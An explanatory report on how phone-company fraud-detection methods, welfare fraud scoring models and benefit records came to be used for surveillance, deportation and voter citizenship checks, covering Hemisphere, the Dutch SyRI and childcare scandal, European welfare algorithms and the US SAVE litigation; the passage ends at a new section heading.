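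The FBI said it had made these requests infrequently and never for email, and an official put them at a small share of the tens of thousands of record demands it made each year. The request was often standard text in the letters, and some officials who signed them did not know they were asking for a community of interest. The law required each letter to assert that the records were relevant to a terrorism investigation. Michael German, a former FBI agent then working for the ACLU, objected that asking the phone company to find the connections let someone outside the bureau determine relevance.

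The FBI stopped the practice early in 2007, apparently in part because the Justice Department's inspector general had begun asking about its use of national security letters. In December 2008 the FBI issued rules that allowed such requests again if a senior FBI lawyer approved them and the investigators explained why the additional numbers mattered.

### The National Security Agency and the phone companies' records

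The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications intelligence, faced the same technical problem as a fraud team. According to Government Executive's *NSA program broader than previously described* (2006), its analysts needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of call records to establish what "normal" calling looked like before they could recognise anything suspicious. When they started from ten phone numbers, each further layer of callers multiplied the total.

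In a court declaration quoted by the blog emptywheel, the NSA said that phone companies handed over records they already kept for purposes "such as billing and fraud prevention". The government's own statement is strong evidence of a data transfer, but it does not indicate that the agency took over any fraud software.

The New York Times' *Taking Spying to Higher Level* (2006) reported that AT&T held records of 1.92 trillion calls, going back decades, at a data centre in Kansas. Some advocates of data mining thought the government was searching the wrong data. John Arquilla, who had been a consultant on Total Information Awareness, Admiral John Poindexter's data-mining project, called checking every phone call "old think" and would have preferred the agencies to analyse public sources, such as internet chat rooms that Al Qaeda used.

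The government defended the NSA's collection of call records under a law that let it obtain records relevant to an authorised investigation. It conceded that most of the call records were not directly relevant, but argued that the whole collection was, because searching it might later reveal the few that mattered. A bank or phone company could make much the same argument for a fraud system. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the government's argument, holding that it had no "limiting principle" and would equally cover everyone's financial records and email data. The Justice Department's inspector general, DOJ OIG, notes that other judges had previously accepted the government's reading of the law. Congress prohibited bulk collection under that law the same year.

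### Hemisphere

Shane and Moynihan (2013), in *Drug Agents Use Vast Phone Trove, Eclipsing N.S.A.’s*, revealed that for at least six years drug investigators had been able to search decades of AT&T's call records by subpoena, through a programme called Hemisphere. In a letter to the attorney general, Ron Wyden (2023), a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote that the White House drug policy office paid AT&T to search records that went back to 1987 and grew by four billion a day. The records included calls that AT&T carried for other phone companies, so they could cover people who had never been AT&T customers.

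One of the main tasks was to find the new number of a suspect who had thrown away a phone. Crump (2013), in *The Vast, Troubling Call Database Drug Agents Use to Identify Burner Phones*, explains that the search was for a number with the same calling pattern as the old one. AT&T's Repetitive Debtors Database had recognised returning debtors in the same way.

The systems are closely similar and come from the same company, but this is circumstantial evidence that one grew out of the other. emptywheel's *The Hemisphere Decks* (2014) suggests another possible origin. From 2002 to 2006, phone company staff worked on the FBI's premises, and AT&T's staff offered community-of-interest tracking. The FBI closed that service in 2006, and Hemisphere began the next year. emptywheel was not yet sure of this theory. Fraud detection is therefore a plausible origin for Hemisphere's methods, but the link is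 less well documented than the one to the FBI's requests.

The Justice Department defended the programme as no different from the long-standing practice of sending phone companies subpoenas. But investigators got answers in hours, where an ordinary subpoena might take months, and could obtain the call records of everyone a suspect had spoken to. The searches for replacement phones raised a harder legal question. In The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* (2025), Jeramie Scott of EPIC, the privacy group that also opposed the changes to SAVE, argues that such a subpoena entitles an agency to a company's business records. But a search for a replacement phone apparently required AT&T to analyse those records and create something new.

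Officials at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also had doubts about Hemisphere, but these stayed secret until 2025. In 2007 a supervisor asked for assurance that the programme was lawful, and the agency's lawyers began a review but never finished it. In 2008 a senior agent wrote of "major concerns". Lawyers then approved a protocol for requests, but nobody sent it to agents in the field. In August 2010 the FBI suspended all its own use of Hemisphere, and months later allowed it again with limits.

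A DEA lawyer finally drafted an analysis in 2012–13, concluding that the programme was defensible but that it might be "prudent as a matter of policy" not to use these subpoenas for one type of mobile phone data. According to DOJ OIG, the DEA neither finalised the memo nor followed that advice. It remained the largest user, with about nine times as many requests as the FBI. The phone company was more careful. After the inspector general's earlier report on national security letters, its lawyers insisted that each subpoena for the advanced searches expressly state that the company was acting under legal compulsion.

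The limits on what the service could be used for were loose. The officials in Houston who administered the money told Wyden's staff that searches did not have to concern drugs, and that any federal, state, local or tribal police officer could contact AT&T's analyst directly. This conflicts with a White House paper that Wyden published with the letter, according to which audits kept the service "strictly limited to counternarcotics investigations". In most states a subpoena was enough, and many agencies can issue those themselves. California and Texas required a court order.

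Agents were instructed never to mention Hemisphere in an official document. If a case was going to court, they obtained the same records again with an ordinary subpoena, a practice known as "parallel construction". Defendants who did not know about the Hemisphere search could not challenge it in court. The programme also did not undergo the privacy assessment that federal law would have required if the DEA had paid for it directly. The White House paid for it instead, through a grant scheme for regional anti-drug offices.

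The White House grants listed in Wyden's letter add up to about $6.2 million between 2009 and 2022, a low price for access to trillions of records, probably because AT&T already had the database and the staff. The grants stopped in 2013, the year of the newspaper story, but the service continued as "Data Analytical Services", and some regional offices paid AT&T themselves. White House funding returned in 2017, paused in 2021 and resumed in 2022. In September 2024, according to The Intercept, the Biden administration told Wyden's office that it had stopped funding the programme. The searches may have continued anyway, as they did the last time the White House stopped paying.

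## How did European welfare fraud checks turn into scoring of claimants?

American police and intelligence agencies took up methods and records that a phone company had built for its own use. In European welfare systems, most of the records stayed with the agencies that already held them, but officials changed what they looked for. A caseworker checks a claim against evidence about it, such as a payslip, whereas officials use a scoring model to find people with traits that past cases have linked to wrongdoing, and the agency investigates those who show the most of these traits. The change is most fully documented in the Netherlands, where a court, a regulator and a parliamentary inquiry each examined part of it.

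### SyRI

The Hague District Court's judgment in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces SyRI back to 2003, when Dutch agencies agreed to form joint "intervention teams" against benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal work. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared water companies' consumption figures with the household details of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. High water use by someone who claims to live alone may point to an undeclared partner, and very low use may mean the person lives elsewhere. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project. In response, government investigators moved the matching into a closed environment known as the "black box", where they also developed risk profiles.

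The Dutch parliament gave this practice a legal basis from January 2014, under the name SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system"). Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the labour inspectorate and the immigration service could ask the social affairs minister to link their records for a particular project. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, permits, past fines and whether an immigrant had to take a civic integration course.

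A foundation that handled data for municipalities replaced names and addresses with codes, then ran the linked records through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, and more points for rarer signs. With a cut-off of 10 points, for example, a person on social assistance might be flagged for having a bank account unknown to the benefits office (7 points) and renting several lock-up garages (4 points), though neither alone would be enough. The foundation restored the names of everyone above the cut-off and passed their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which people were worth investigating. The minister then sent a "risk report" on each person they chose to the agencies that had asked. The analysts' judgment mattered a great deal because points for rarity partly measure how unusual a person is, whatever the reason.

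The government targeted SyRI at particular districts. The teams had used it or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and 19 of the 21 they completed took a "neighbourhood-oriented approach". Five more projects came after the new law, in places such as Rotterdam, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. At the hearing the State confirmed that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The State therefore examined people because of where they lived. A municipality could send residents a general letter beforehand, but the law did not require anyone to tell a person that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk report on them.

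Privacy groups, lawyers and a trade union federation took the State to court. On 5 February 2020, the judges ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect because the law failed to strike the fair balance that the right to private life requires. They accepted much of the government's case, agreeing that fraud was costly, that the law's purposes were specific enough, and that the State did not have to prove SyRI's effectiveness in advance.

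The judges' main reason was secrecy. The State had not disclosed the model, the warning signs or how it had validated them, so a person could hardly contest a risk report and the court could not check the model. The judges also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for the system. Each agency decided for itself whether its records were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand.

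The claimants argued that SyRI was discriminatory because investigators who search only poor districts will find irregularities there and so confirm the districts' reputation. The court found a real risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example with low income or an immigrant background, but could not tell whether it had because the judges had not seen the model. The court also refused to order the State to disclose the model or destroy the data, and it left in force the separate section of the law that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, and several cities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

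### The tax blacklist and the childcare scandal

SyRI had a statute, but the Dutch tax authority ran a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, called FSV, without one. The regulator's decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' (AP) *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), dates the violations from November 2013 to February 2020. The list held 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reported that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour or a jealous ex could be enough to put someone on it. People on the list had no way to get off it, and many employees could see it.

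The regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million for six violations, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis. Another €750,000 was for failing to describe the list's purpose in advance, which meant nobody could say when a use of the list had gone beyond that purpose. The fine for wrong and outdated entries was also €750,000. The rest was for weak security, keeping data too long, and waiting more than a year to consult the authority's own privacy officer.

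Closing the list also left a backlog of fraud tips. *Over 25,000 fraud cases on the shelf at Dutch tax office* (NL Times, October 2022) reported that the tips were waiting for a delayed replacement system, though the authority still had other ways to detect fraud.

Between 2004 and 2019, the same authority also wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It stopped their payments and demanded back everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. The authority also admitted singling out 11,000 people for extra scrutiny. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the institutions involved had been "blind to people, blind to justice". The regulator fined the authority €2.75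 million for discriminatory practices in its childcare work, which included using applicants' nationality as a sign of risk.

The algorithm that news reports often blame for the scandal was only part of the cause. Software helped choose whom officials checked, and its use of nationality made the choice discriminatory. But the tax office ruined families by demanding full repayment over minor errors, and it would have ruined other families the same way if it had picked parents at random.

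Redress has been slow and expensive. By February 2024 the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). Dutch News (2026) reports more than 33,000 acknowledged victim families and cites an estimate by the broadcaster NOS that compensation may cost €14 billion. The number of victims is now disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on internal emails and seven closely involved sources, that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), each received €30,000 or more despite officials' warnings, a total of at least €600 million.

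The Dutch government also used data matching to help victims. Its *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) describes how a minister compared records going back to 2005 to find affected parents whose children had gone into care, and offered them a support team and free legal aid.

### Scoring models in Rotterdam, Sweden, France and Denmark

Outsiders never tested SyRI's model. Investigators have since examined scoring in several other places, and the strength of their findings depends largely on the material they obtained.

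Rotterdam gave investigative journalists the most access. From 2017 the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help decide which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The journalism group Lighthouse Reports (2023) persuaded the city to hand over the model itself, so its reporters could examine every input and design choice. Outside researchers usually have to infer a model's behaviour from its results.

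The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and marital status. Ethnicity was not one of them, but language and neighbourhood can act as *proxies* for it, meaning that they carry much the same information. The inputs also included caseworkers' impressions. WIRED, which investigated jointly with Lighthouse Reports, cites a note that a claimant's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" were unsuitable for a job application. The same office thus used a remark that a caseworker wrote to help someone find work as evidence about whether she was cheating.

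The journalists found that the model was biased by gender and ethnic background. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write that it affected migrant mothers in deprived areas most, and argue that a close reading of its categories could have revealed this before the city started using it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

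Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published. According to WIRED, government-backed auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked producing biased results. Van Schie and colleagues write that the city stopped using the model for good in 2023. So Rotterdam had continued to score welfare recipients with its own model after dropping SyRI in 2019.

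Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city's developers adjusted their model's training data to reduce wrongful flags on people with a migrant background. In a live pilot, the model showed bias against other groups, and the city abandoned the project. The pilot shows that a city can test carefully for bias in old cases and still get biased results in new ones, though one failure doesn't prove that fair scoring is impossible.

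In **Sweden**, the Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to flag parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports began requesting information in October 2021, and over three years the agency and other authorities refused nearly all of its dozens of requests. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet eventually obtained an unpublished dataset of thousands of applicants whom the algorithm had flagged, but they did not obtain the model.

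Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) reports that the joint analysis found the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. Many of those under investigation did not know that an algorithm had selected them. In June 2025 IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inquiry, and the welfare agency then withdrew the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* closes the case without ruling on whether the scoring had been lawful.

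France runs the largest of these systems. The family benefits fund, CNAF, analyses data on more than 32 million people every month, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). *Application Instituting Proceedings* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2024), which opened a court case against the fund, describes a score between 0 and 1 for each recipient, with a higher score making a check more likely. The claimants in the case object that low income and unemployment raised the score. The model looks for large, long-running overpayments, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud.

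CNAF's own figures, which went to its ethics committee in November 2025, are the best measurement of disparity. Single-parent families made up 27% of the cases of long, large overpayment that CNAF's model was meant to find. They made up 49% of the highest 1% of scores in that model, in use since 2018, and people with those scores were the most likely to face a check. Even an accurate ranking would over-represent single parents among the highest scores if they were somewhat more likely than others to be overpaid, so the gap does not by itself prove a faulty calculation. But it does show that the burden of the checks falls disproportionately on single parents, and a court may require CNAF to justify that burden even if the model predicts well.

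CNAF had earlier confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. It introduced a new model in January 2026 and published the code on 15 January. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomed the publication but said a 2025 internal study had acknowledged discriminatory effects. The digital-rights group leads the case, which opened before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024 and now has the support of 25 organisations. In a later filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) argued that the new model also discriminates, and does so directly, since the published code shows how much each personal characteristic raises the odds of selection. The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there appears to have been no ruling yet.

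CNAF defends its checks by their results, reporting 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals cover every kind of check, so they don't show how much the scoring contributed, and the increase came before the new model. Minutes of the November meeting record a possible alternative, noting that the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights body, has encouraged agencies since 2017 to give up such targeting, which would mean selecting people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously.

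Denmark's system uses the widest range of data of the cases here, but it is also the least well measured. The welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, can merge public records on millions of residents, and Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) found that it monitors people connected to claimants as well as the claimants themselves. One model, called "Really Single", estimates whether a person who claims as single actually has a partner, partly by looking for "unusual" living arrangements. Another looks for ties to countries outside the European Economic Area as a sign that a claimant may have moved abroad. Amnesty International reports that people under investigation described feeling as if they were "sitting at the end of a gun".

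Amnesty's researchers investigated for more than two years, but the authorities refused them the code and data, so they had to rely on interviews and partly blacked-out documents. They could conclude only that the system "risks discriminating", and could not measure how often it does. A model that treats unusual households as suspicious will plainly burden families who live with grandparents or apart from a spouse more than others, but how much more is unknown. Amnesty also suggested that the system amounts to social scoring, which the European Union's AI Act bans. The agency denies this, and GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation, notes that the authorities disputed specific findings. No withdrawal of the Danish models has come to light.

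### Britain's bank checks

The United Kingdom's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 requires banks to check their customers' accounts against the rules for a benefit. It does not score claimants, and is closer to the computer matching that American states used in the 1980s.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends a bank an "eligibility verification notice". The bank looks for accounts that receive certain benefits, such as Universal Credit, the main payment for people on low incomes, and reports those that appear to break an eligibility rule. Signs include savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit, and spending that suggests a longer stay abroad than the rules allow. According to CPAG, a child poverty charity, the Act allows these requests so that the department can find incorrect benefit payments.

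Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?*, written for the consumer group Which?, explains that the DWP cannot look into accounts itself and that banks may share only limited information, not lists of transactions. A person at the department must look into a case before changing anyone's benefit, and an independent reviewer reports on how officials use the power. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) sets out the details, but breaking it does not in itself make anyone liable in court. The department could start issuing notices once it published the code on 14 May 2026, but the law firm Hogan Lovells says in *Banks’ and EMIs’ new information and account direct deduction obligations* that it has promised a "test and learn" period first.

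The government expected the whole Act, including its new powers to recover debts, to save about £1.5 billion over five years. That averages £0.3 billion a year, or around 3% of the annual cost of benefit fraud and error, which Flanagan gives as £9.5 billion.

Privacy campaigners object that the banks must search the accounts of people whom nobody suspects, and the search does cover every claimant with an account at the bank. The department answers, also accurately, that a match is not an accusation and that officials see only the accounts that match, which are a small part of those searched. The fairness of the search will depend on how officials treat the matches, since a balance over the limit can have an innocent explanation, as it often did when Massachusetts matched welfare and bank records in 1982. The British rule that a person must first examine each case guards against treating such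 balances as fraud, if the department has enough staff to examine cases properly.

### Beyond welfare and tax

The investigations in Rotterdam, Sweden, France and Denmark document scoring and, to differing degrees, discrimination, but not the use of scores by police or immigration officers. The British Act moves data in the opposite direction, from banks into the welfare system.

SyRI came closest to sending its results outside the welfare system. The police and the prosecution service sat on the steering group that advised on its projects. They could not request a project themselves, but the law let them obtain risk reports for their own duties. The immigration service could take part in a project as a full member. The judgment shows that the law permitted officials to pass on reports, but it records no case in which they did, so it leaves open whether this happened.

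A later Dutch law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS), openly allows wider data sharing. It took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships. Government of the Netherlands' *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes one that deals with problems that involve police, care services and municipalities, such as domestic violence and youth crime, and others that fight organised crime and pursue criminal assets. Private bodies such as banks can take part. The groups that had defeated SyRI urged the Senate to reject the bill. Privacy First warned in *'Big Brother law' dangerous recipe for series of new benefits scandals* that agencies could share mere suspicions and sensitive data, such as sexual orientation, about people and those close to them.

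The comparison with SyRI is fair insofar as both link records across many bodies. Unlike SyRI, the new law names its partnerships and is aimed mainly at serious crime, so it is not designed to score benefit claimants by district. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, people are also notified when the partners exchange their data, which never happened under SyRI. The Hague court had objected to how SyRI worked but upheld the agencies' general power to exchange data against fraud, so parliament could still pass a law of this kind.

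## How did US benefit records come to be used for deportation and voter checks?

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to share their records with one another, citing fraud, waste and abuse. EPIC's *League of Women Voters v. DHS (Modified SAVE System)*, a case page by one of the groups suing over what followed, quotes the order's main terms. Agency heads had to give federal officials, including staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records". Trump had set up the department in January as a cost-cutting team. The order also called for "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from every state programme that receives federal money, even if an outside company holds the data.

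Trump signed a second order on 25 March, this one about elections. It directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give state and local officials systems for checking voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to make its databases available for these checks. It also directed the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting noncitizens who had registered to vote.

EPIC treats the two orders as parts of one plan to consolidate personal data. The court record links the second order to the changes to SAVE, the government's system for checking immigration status. The fraud order made data sharing between agencies general policy but did not directly instruct them to check voters.

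### SAVE before and after May 2025

Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check eligibility for benefits. For almost four decades, officials normally looked up one person at a time, using a number issued by the immigration authorities. Most people born in the United States do not have such a number.

States had been using SAVE to check voters since 2005, but it was of little use without a voter's immigration number, which election offices often do not have. In October 2024 Florida and Texas filed separate lawsuits arguing that DHS was failing in a legal duty to answer their questions about citizenship. Iowa, Indiana and Ohio later joined Florida's suit. Some of the pressure for a larger system therefore came from the states, months before Trump's order.

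On 15 May 2025 DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an information-sharing agreement, and a week later DHS launched the new version. Unlike the old one, it searched Social Security records, which extended it to citizens by birth. It also accepted a Social Security number, or only the last four digits, in place of an immigration number, and let officials upload a list of people instead of entering them one by one.

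SAVE completed 24.7 million checks in fiscal 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emergency Motion for an Immediate Administrative Stay and Stay Pending Appeal* (2026). The department's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) puts the fiscal 2025 total at 198.9 million, although the new version ran for only about the last four months of that year. Voters were a minority of the people checked. Federal agencies submitted more than 298 million requests, in line with presidential orders to keep benefits from ineligible immigrants, while the states had checked about 65 million voters. The Department of Transportation also required states to use the system for commercial driving licences.

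Most of the growth was therefore in eligibility checks, the purpose for which Congress created SAVE. But a state can now check people who have not applied for anything, and whom the old system could not have found.

### The route of a query

An election official uploads a spreadsheet listing each voter's name, date of birth, full or partial Social Security number and the reason for the check. DHS passes the details to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its master file of everyone who has applied for a number.

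The reply to DHS states separately whether the number, the name and the date of birth match. It also includes a code for citizenship, the state or country of birth, any immigration number on file, and whether the person has died. If the state supplied only four digits of the number, DHS receives all nine, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's decision in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The state sees only part of this, chiefly a status or an instruction to send more information.

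If Social Security records show that the voter is a citizen, the search ends. If they suggest otherwise and either agency has an immigration number for the person, SAVE searches 16 more government systems, and an analyst can then search by hand. If neither agency has one, the automatic search stops and the state receives a request to resubmit with more information.

The agreement that states sign requires them to ask a voter for proof of citizenship whenever SAVE returns anything other than "U.S. citizen". DHS correctly stresses that SAVE never declares anyone a noncitizen, but the voter still has to resolve an unclear answer. In Texas, a voter had 30 days to do so before losing their registration.

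### Citizens whom the records get wrong

Social Security's citizenship data record a person's status when they last dealt with the agency. Immigrants who become citizens have no duty to report the change until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. Someone who got a Social Security number as a foreign student and became a citizen ten years later may still be on file as a foreign student.

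In its own privacy assessments from July and September 2025, DHS warned that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could cause "incomplete or false results" and recorded that the change to SAVE was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act.

Four members of the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, gave sworn statements about their experiences in Texas. All were naturalised citizens with outdated Social Security records. Two sent proof of citizenship in time and kept their registrations. The state cancelled the other two members' registrations, one without her knowledge, and both registrations were still cancelled at the time of their statements. Texas had also announced that it would refer anyone who had voted and was deemed a noncitizen to the state attorney general for investigation.

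It is harder to establish how often SAVE wrongly flags citizens. By July 2026, it had flagged 28,635 registered voters as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300 of those checked. In Travis County, which includes Austin, an investigation found that a quarter of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship. Texas, which had joined the case on the government's side, did not dispute the figure. The true share of citizens among those flagged in the county was probably at least that high, since others may have been citizens whose proof was not on file. If the same share held everywhere, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 7,000 citizens, but one county is a weak basis for a national estimate.

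The government can use these numbers to show that the system cleared nearly everyone without troubling them and found thousands of registrations worth checking. Critics can reply that the errors fall almost entirely on naturalised citizens, and that a flag does not show that a noncitizen voted.

### The ruling of 22 June 2026

The League of Women Voters and EPIC sued over the new SAVE system in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, of the federal trial court in Washington, at first declined to suspend it because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. By the time she gave full judgment in June 2026, states had run their voter lists through the system and the plaintiffs could name citizens who had lost their registrations. She ruled the system unlawful and set it aside nationwide.

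Part of Sooknanan's reasoning concerns whether the transfer was a "routine use" under the Privacy Act, meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency had collected the records. The same question divided officials over Project Match in 1977. Sooknanan held that people give their details to Social Security to show that they may work and to receive its benefits, and that checking voters is not compatible with those purposes.

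The Justice Department answered that the number has long been an all-purpose identifier, which Americans put on tax returns, bank forms and passport applications. It argued that using the number to confirm that two records belong to the same person therefore fits its purpose. Judge Gregory Katsas, dissenting later in the appeals court, agreed and wrote that Sooknanan had described the purpose "at too low a level of generality".

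The outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the original purpose. If the purpose is "identifying people", almost any data matching is compatible with it. The government's argument is stronger for the Social Security number than for the rest of the file. The states want the citizenship code, which does not identify anyone and which Social Security recorded for other reasons.

Sooknanan also found that the agencies had broken the law by not publishing a notice and inviting comments at least 30 days before the new use. DHS published its notice five months after the launch, when the lawsuit had already begun. The government replied that it had since published the notices and taken comments, so any past breach could not justify blocking the system in future. By that argument, an agency can start a new use without telling the public and correct the breach if somebody sues.

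Her third ground was a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act, which protects Social Security numbers and related records that officials obtain or keep under any law passed since October 1990. The Justice Department argued that the rule did not apply, because the agency has issued numbers since 1936 and has asked for proof of citizenship or immigration status since 1972.

DHS switched off the new features. However, it had settled Florida's lawsuit in November 2025 by promising to keep bulk searches and searches by Social Security number, and on 7 July a federal judge in Florida ordered it to keep that promise. For the rest of the summer, the enlarged system worked only for Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio.

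### The appeals court and the Supreme Court

The government asked the appeals court to suspend Sooknanan's order during the appeal. On 4 September the court refused by two votes to one, mostly on procedural grounds. The government had made its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing the case, and had gone straight to the appeals court even though Sooknanan had invited it to bring them back to her. The majority added that the arguments did not look strong enough anyway.

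The appeals court also rejected the claim that states could not keep accurate lists without the new system. Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS* quotes the court as saying states need only "return to those long-used methods" during the appeal. The site's founder, Marc Elias, is a Democratic election lawyer who filed a brief in the case.

On 25 September the Supreme Court granted the stay by six votes to three. Its unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), accepted that the plaintiffs could probably sue, which the government had denied. A naturalised voter in Louisiana had outdated Social Security records and would likely have had to prove her citizenship, which the Court considered a sufficient injury. But the majority thought the plaintiffs would probably lose because of a 1996 immigration law (8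 U.S.C. §1373).

Section 1373 has three relevant parts:

- **Subsection (a)** forbids any government entity or official to stop another from exchanging information about a person's citizenship or immigration status with the immigration authorities.
- **Subsection (b)** forbids any person or agency to stop a government body from requesting, sending or keeping information about immigration status.
- **Subsection (c)** requires the immigration authorities to answer when a federal, state or local agency asks about someone's status.

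The first two subsections of section 1373 apply "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". The majority reasoned that if nobody may obstruct the exchange of information, Congress must have meant to authorise it. Otherwise a Social Security official could break the privacy laws by handing over the data and section 1373 by withholding them. The majority concluded that section 1373 probably overrides limits on disclosure in other federal laws, and that Congress seems to have envisaged a system much like the new SAVE in subsection (c).

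Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a dissent joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, read the text more narrowly. Section 1373 restrains an "entity", "official", "person" or "agency", and when Congress makes a record confidential, the restriction comes from the law, not from any of them. On her reading, a city could not order its staff to withhold information from immigration officers, but the Privacy Act would still apply. The majority called the distinction "illusory", because somebody always has to invoke a law to withhold a record.

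Jackson's reading fits the words of the prohibition closely. The majority's gives more weight to the "notwithstanding" clauses, which would have less effect if they did not override federal confidentiality laws. The choice matters well beyond voting because, if the majority's reading becomes final, a federal agency could probably send DHS the information it holds about someone's citizenship, whatever privacy law it was collected under. It is less clear whether this would cover a home address, which is not obviously information about status.

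The justices also disagreed about harm. The majority said that the government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not use the system it considered best for answering the states. Jackson objected that this left out citizens who might lose their registrations, complaining that the majority "only looks at one side of the scale" (Stella, *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*).

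The stay is not a final judgment. To grant a stay, the justices must find a reasonable probability that they would take the case, a fair prospect that the government would win it, and a likelihood that refusing the stay would cause irreparable harm. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, the stay lasts until the appeals court has decided the appeal and the Supreme Court has acted on any request to review that decision. If the justices decline to hear the case, the stay ends automatically. The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026, so the enlarged SAVE was running even though the only court to issue a full judgment on it had found it unlawful.

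How much the stay allowed before the November 2026 elections is also disputed. Federal law bars states from systematically removing ineligible voters from their rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. EPIC says this ruled out mass removals based on SAVE. The Justice Department contends that the ban does not protect noncitizens because they were never validly registered. Federal appeals courts have split on the question, and the Supreme Court has agreed to decide it.

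### The Justice Department's demand for voter lists

States decide whether to upload their voters' records to SAVE, but the Justice Department also tried to obtain the records itself. Its Civil Rights Division demanded complete, unredacted voter registration lists from every state and sued those that refused. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Common Cause v. Department of Justice* links this policy to SAVE and describes both cases as challenges to using the system to seek voter data from states.

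The Justice Department relied on a 1960 civil rights law that lets the attorney general demand election records if the demand states its "basis" and "purpose". *Ninth Circuit to Weigh DOJ Voter Roll Demand* (Heisig, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the department had lost all six cases against states that trial judges had decided on the merits, including those before judges Trump had appointed.

Common Cause, a group that campaigns on voting and elections, challenged the whole policy in April 2026. Sooknanan set it aside on 9 October, describing it as an unprecedented policy of "collecting, analyzing, and distributing" the personal information of millions of voters. One fault was that the department's letters to the states lacked the statement of basis and purpose that the 1960 law requires.

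The department appealed a week later and asked for a stay. It argued that it had no single policy, just separate requests, and that the letters only asked states to "please" provide information. On 2 November, Sooknanan (2026) denied the stay in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She noted that the letters used the word "demanding" and that the department's legal advisers had described them as a way to "compel" states to hand over their lists. The department also argued that it had given its reasons in earlier letters about discrepancies in states' survey answers, but those letters had asked for records under a different law.

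The ruling on voter lists was therefore in force in early November, while the one on SAVE was suspended. The difference between the cases may last, because Section 1373 requires DHS to answer the states' questions and the government can present SAVE as its means of doing so. In the voter-list case, the federal government was demanding information from the states, and its demands depended on a law with its own conditions.

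Trump has also ordered DHS to compile "State Citizenship Lists" and send them out. In *Trump v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court calls that instruction an internal directive. The order would go further than SAVE because the federal government would draw up the lists itself instead of answering states' questions about their own voters.

### The government's case for SAVE

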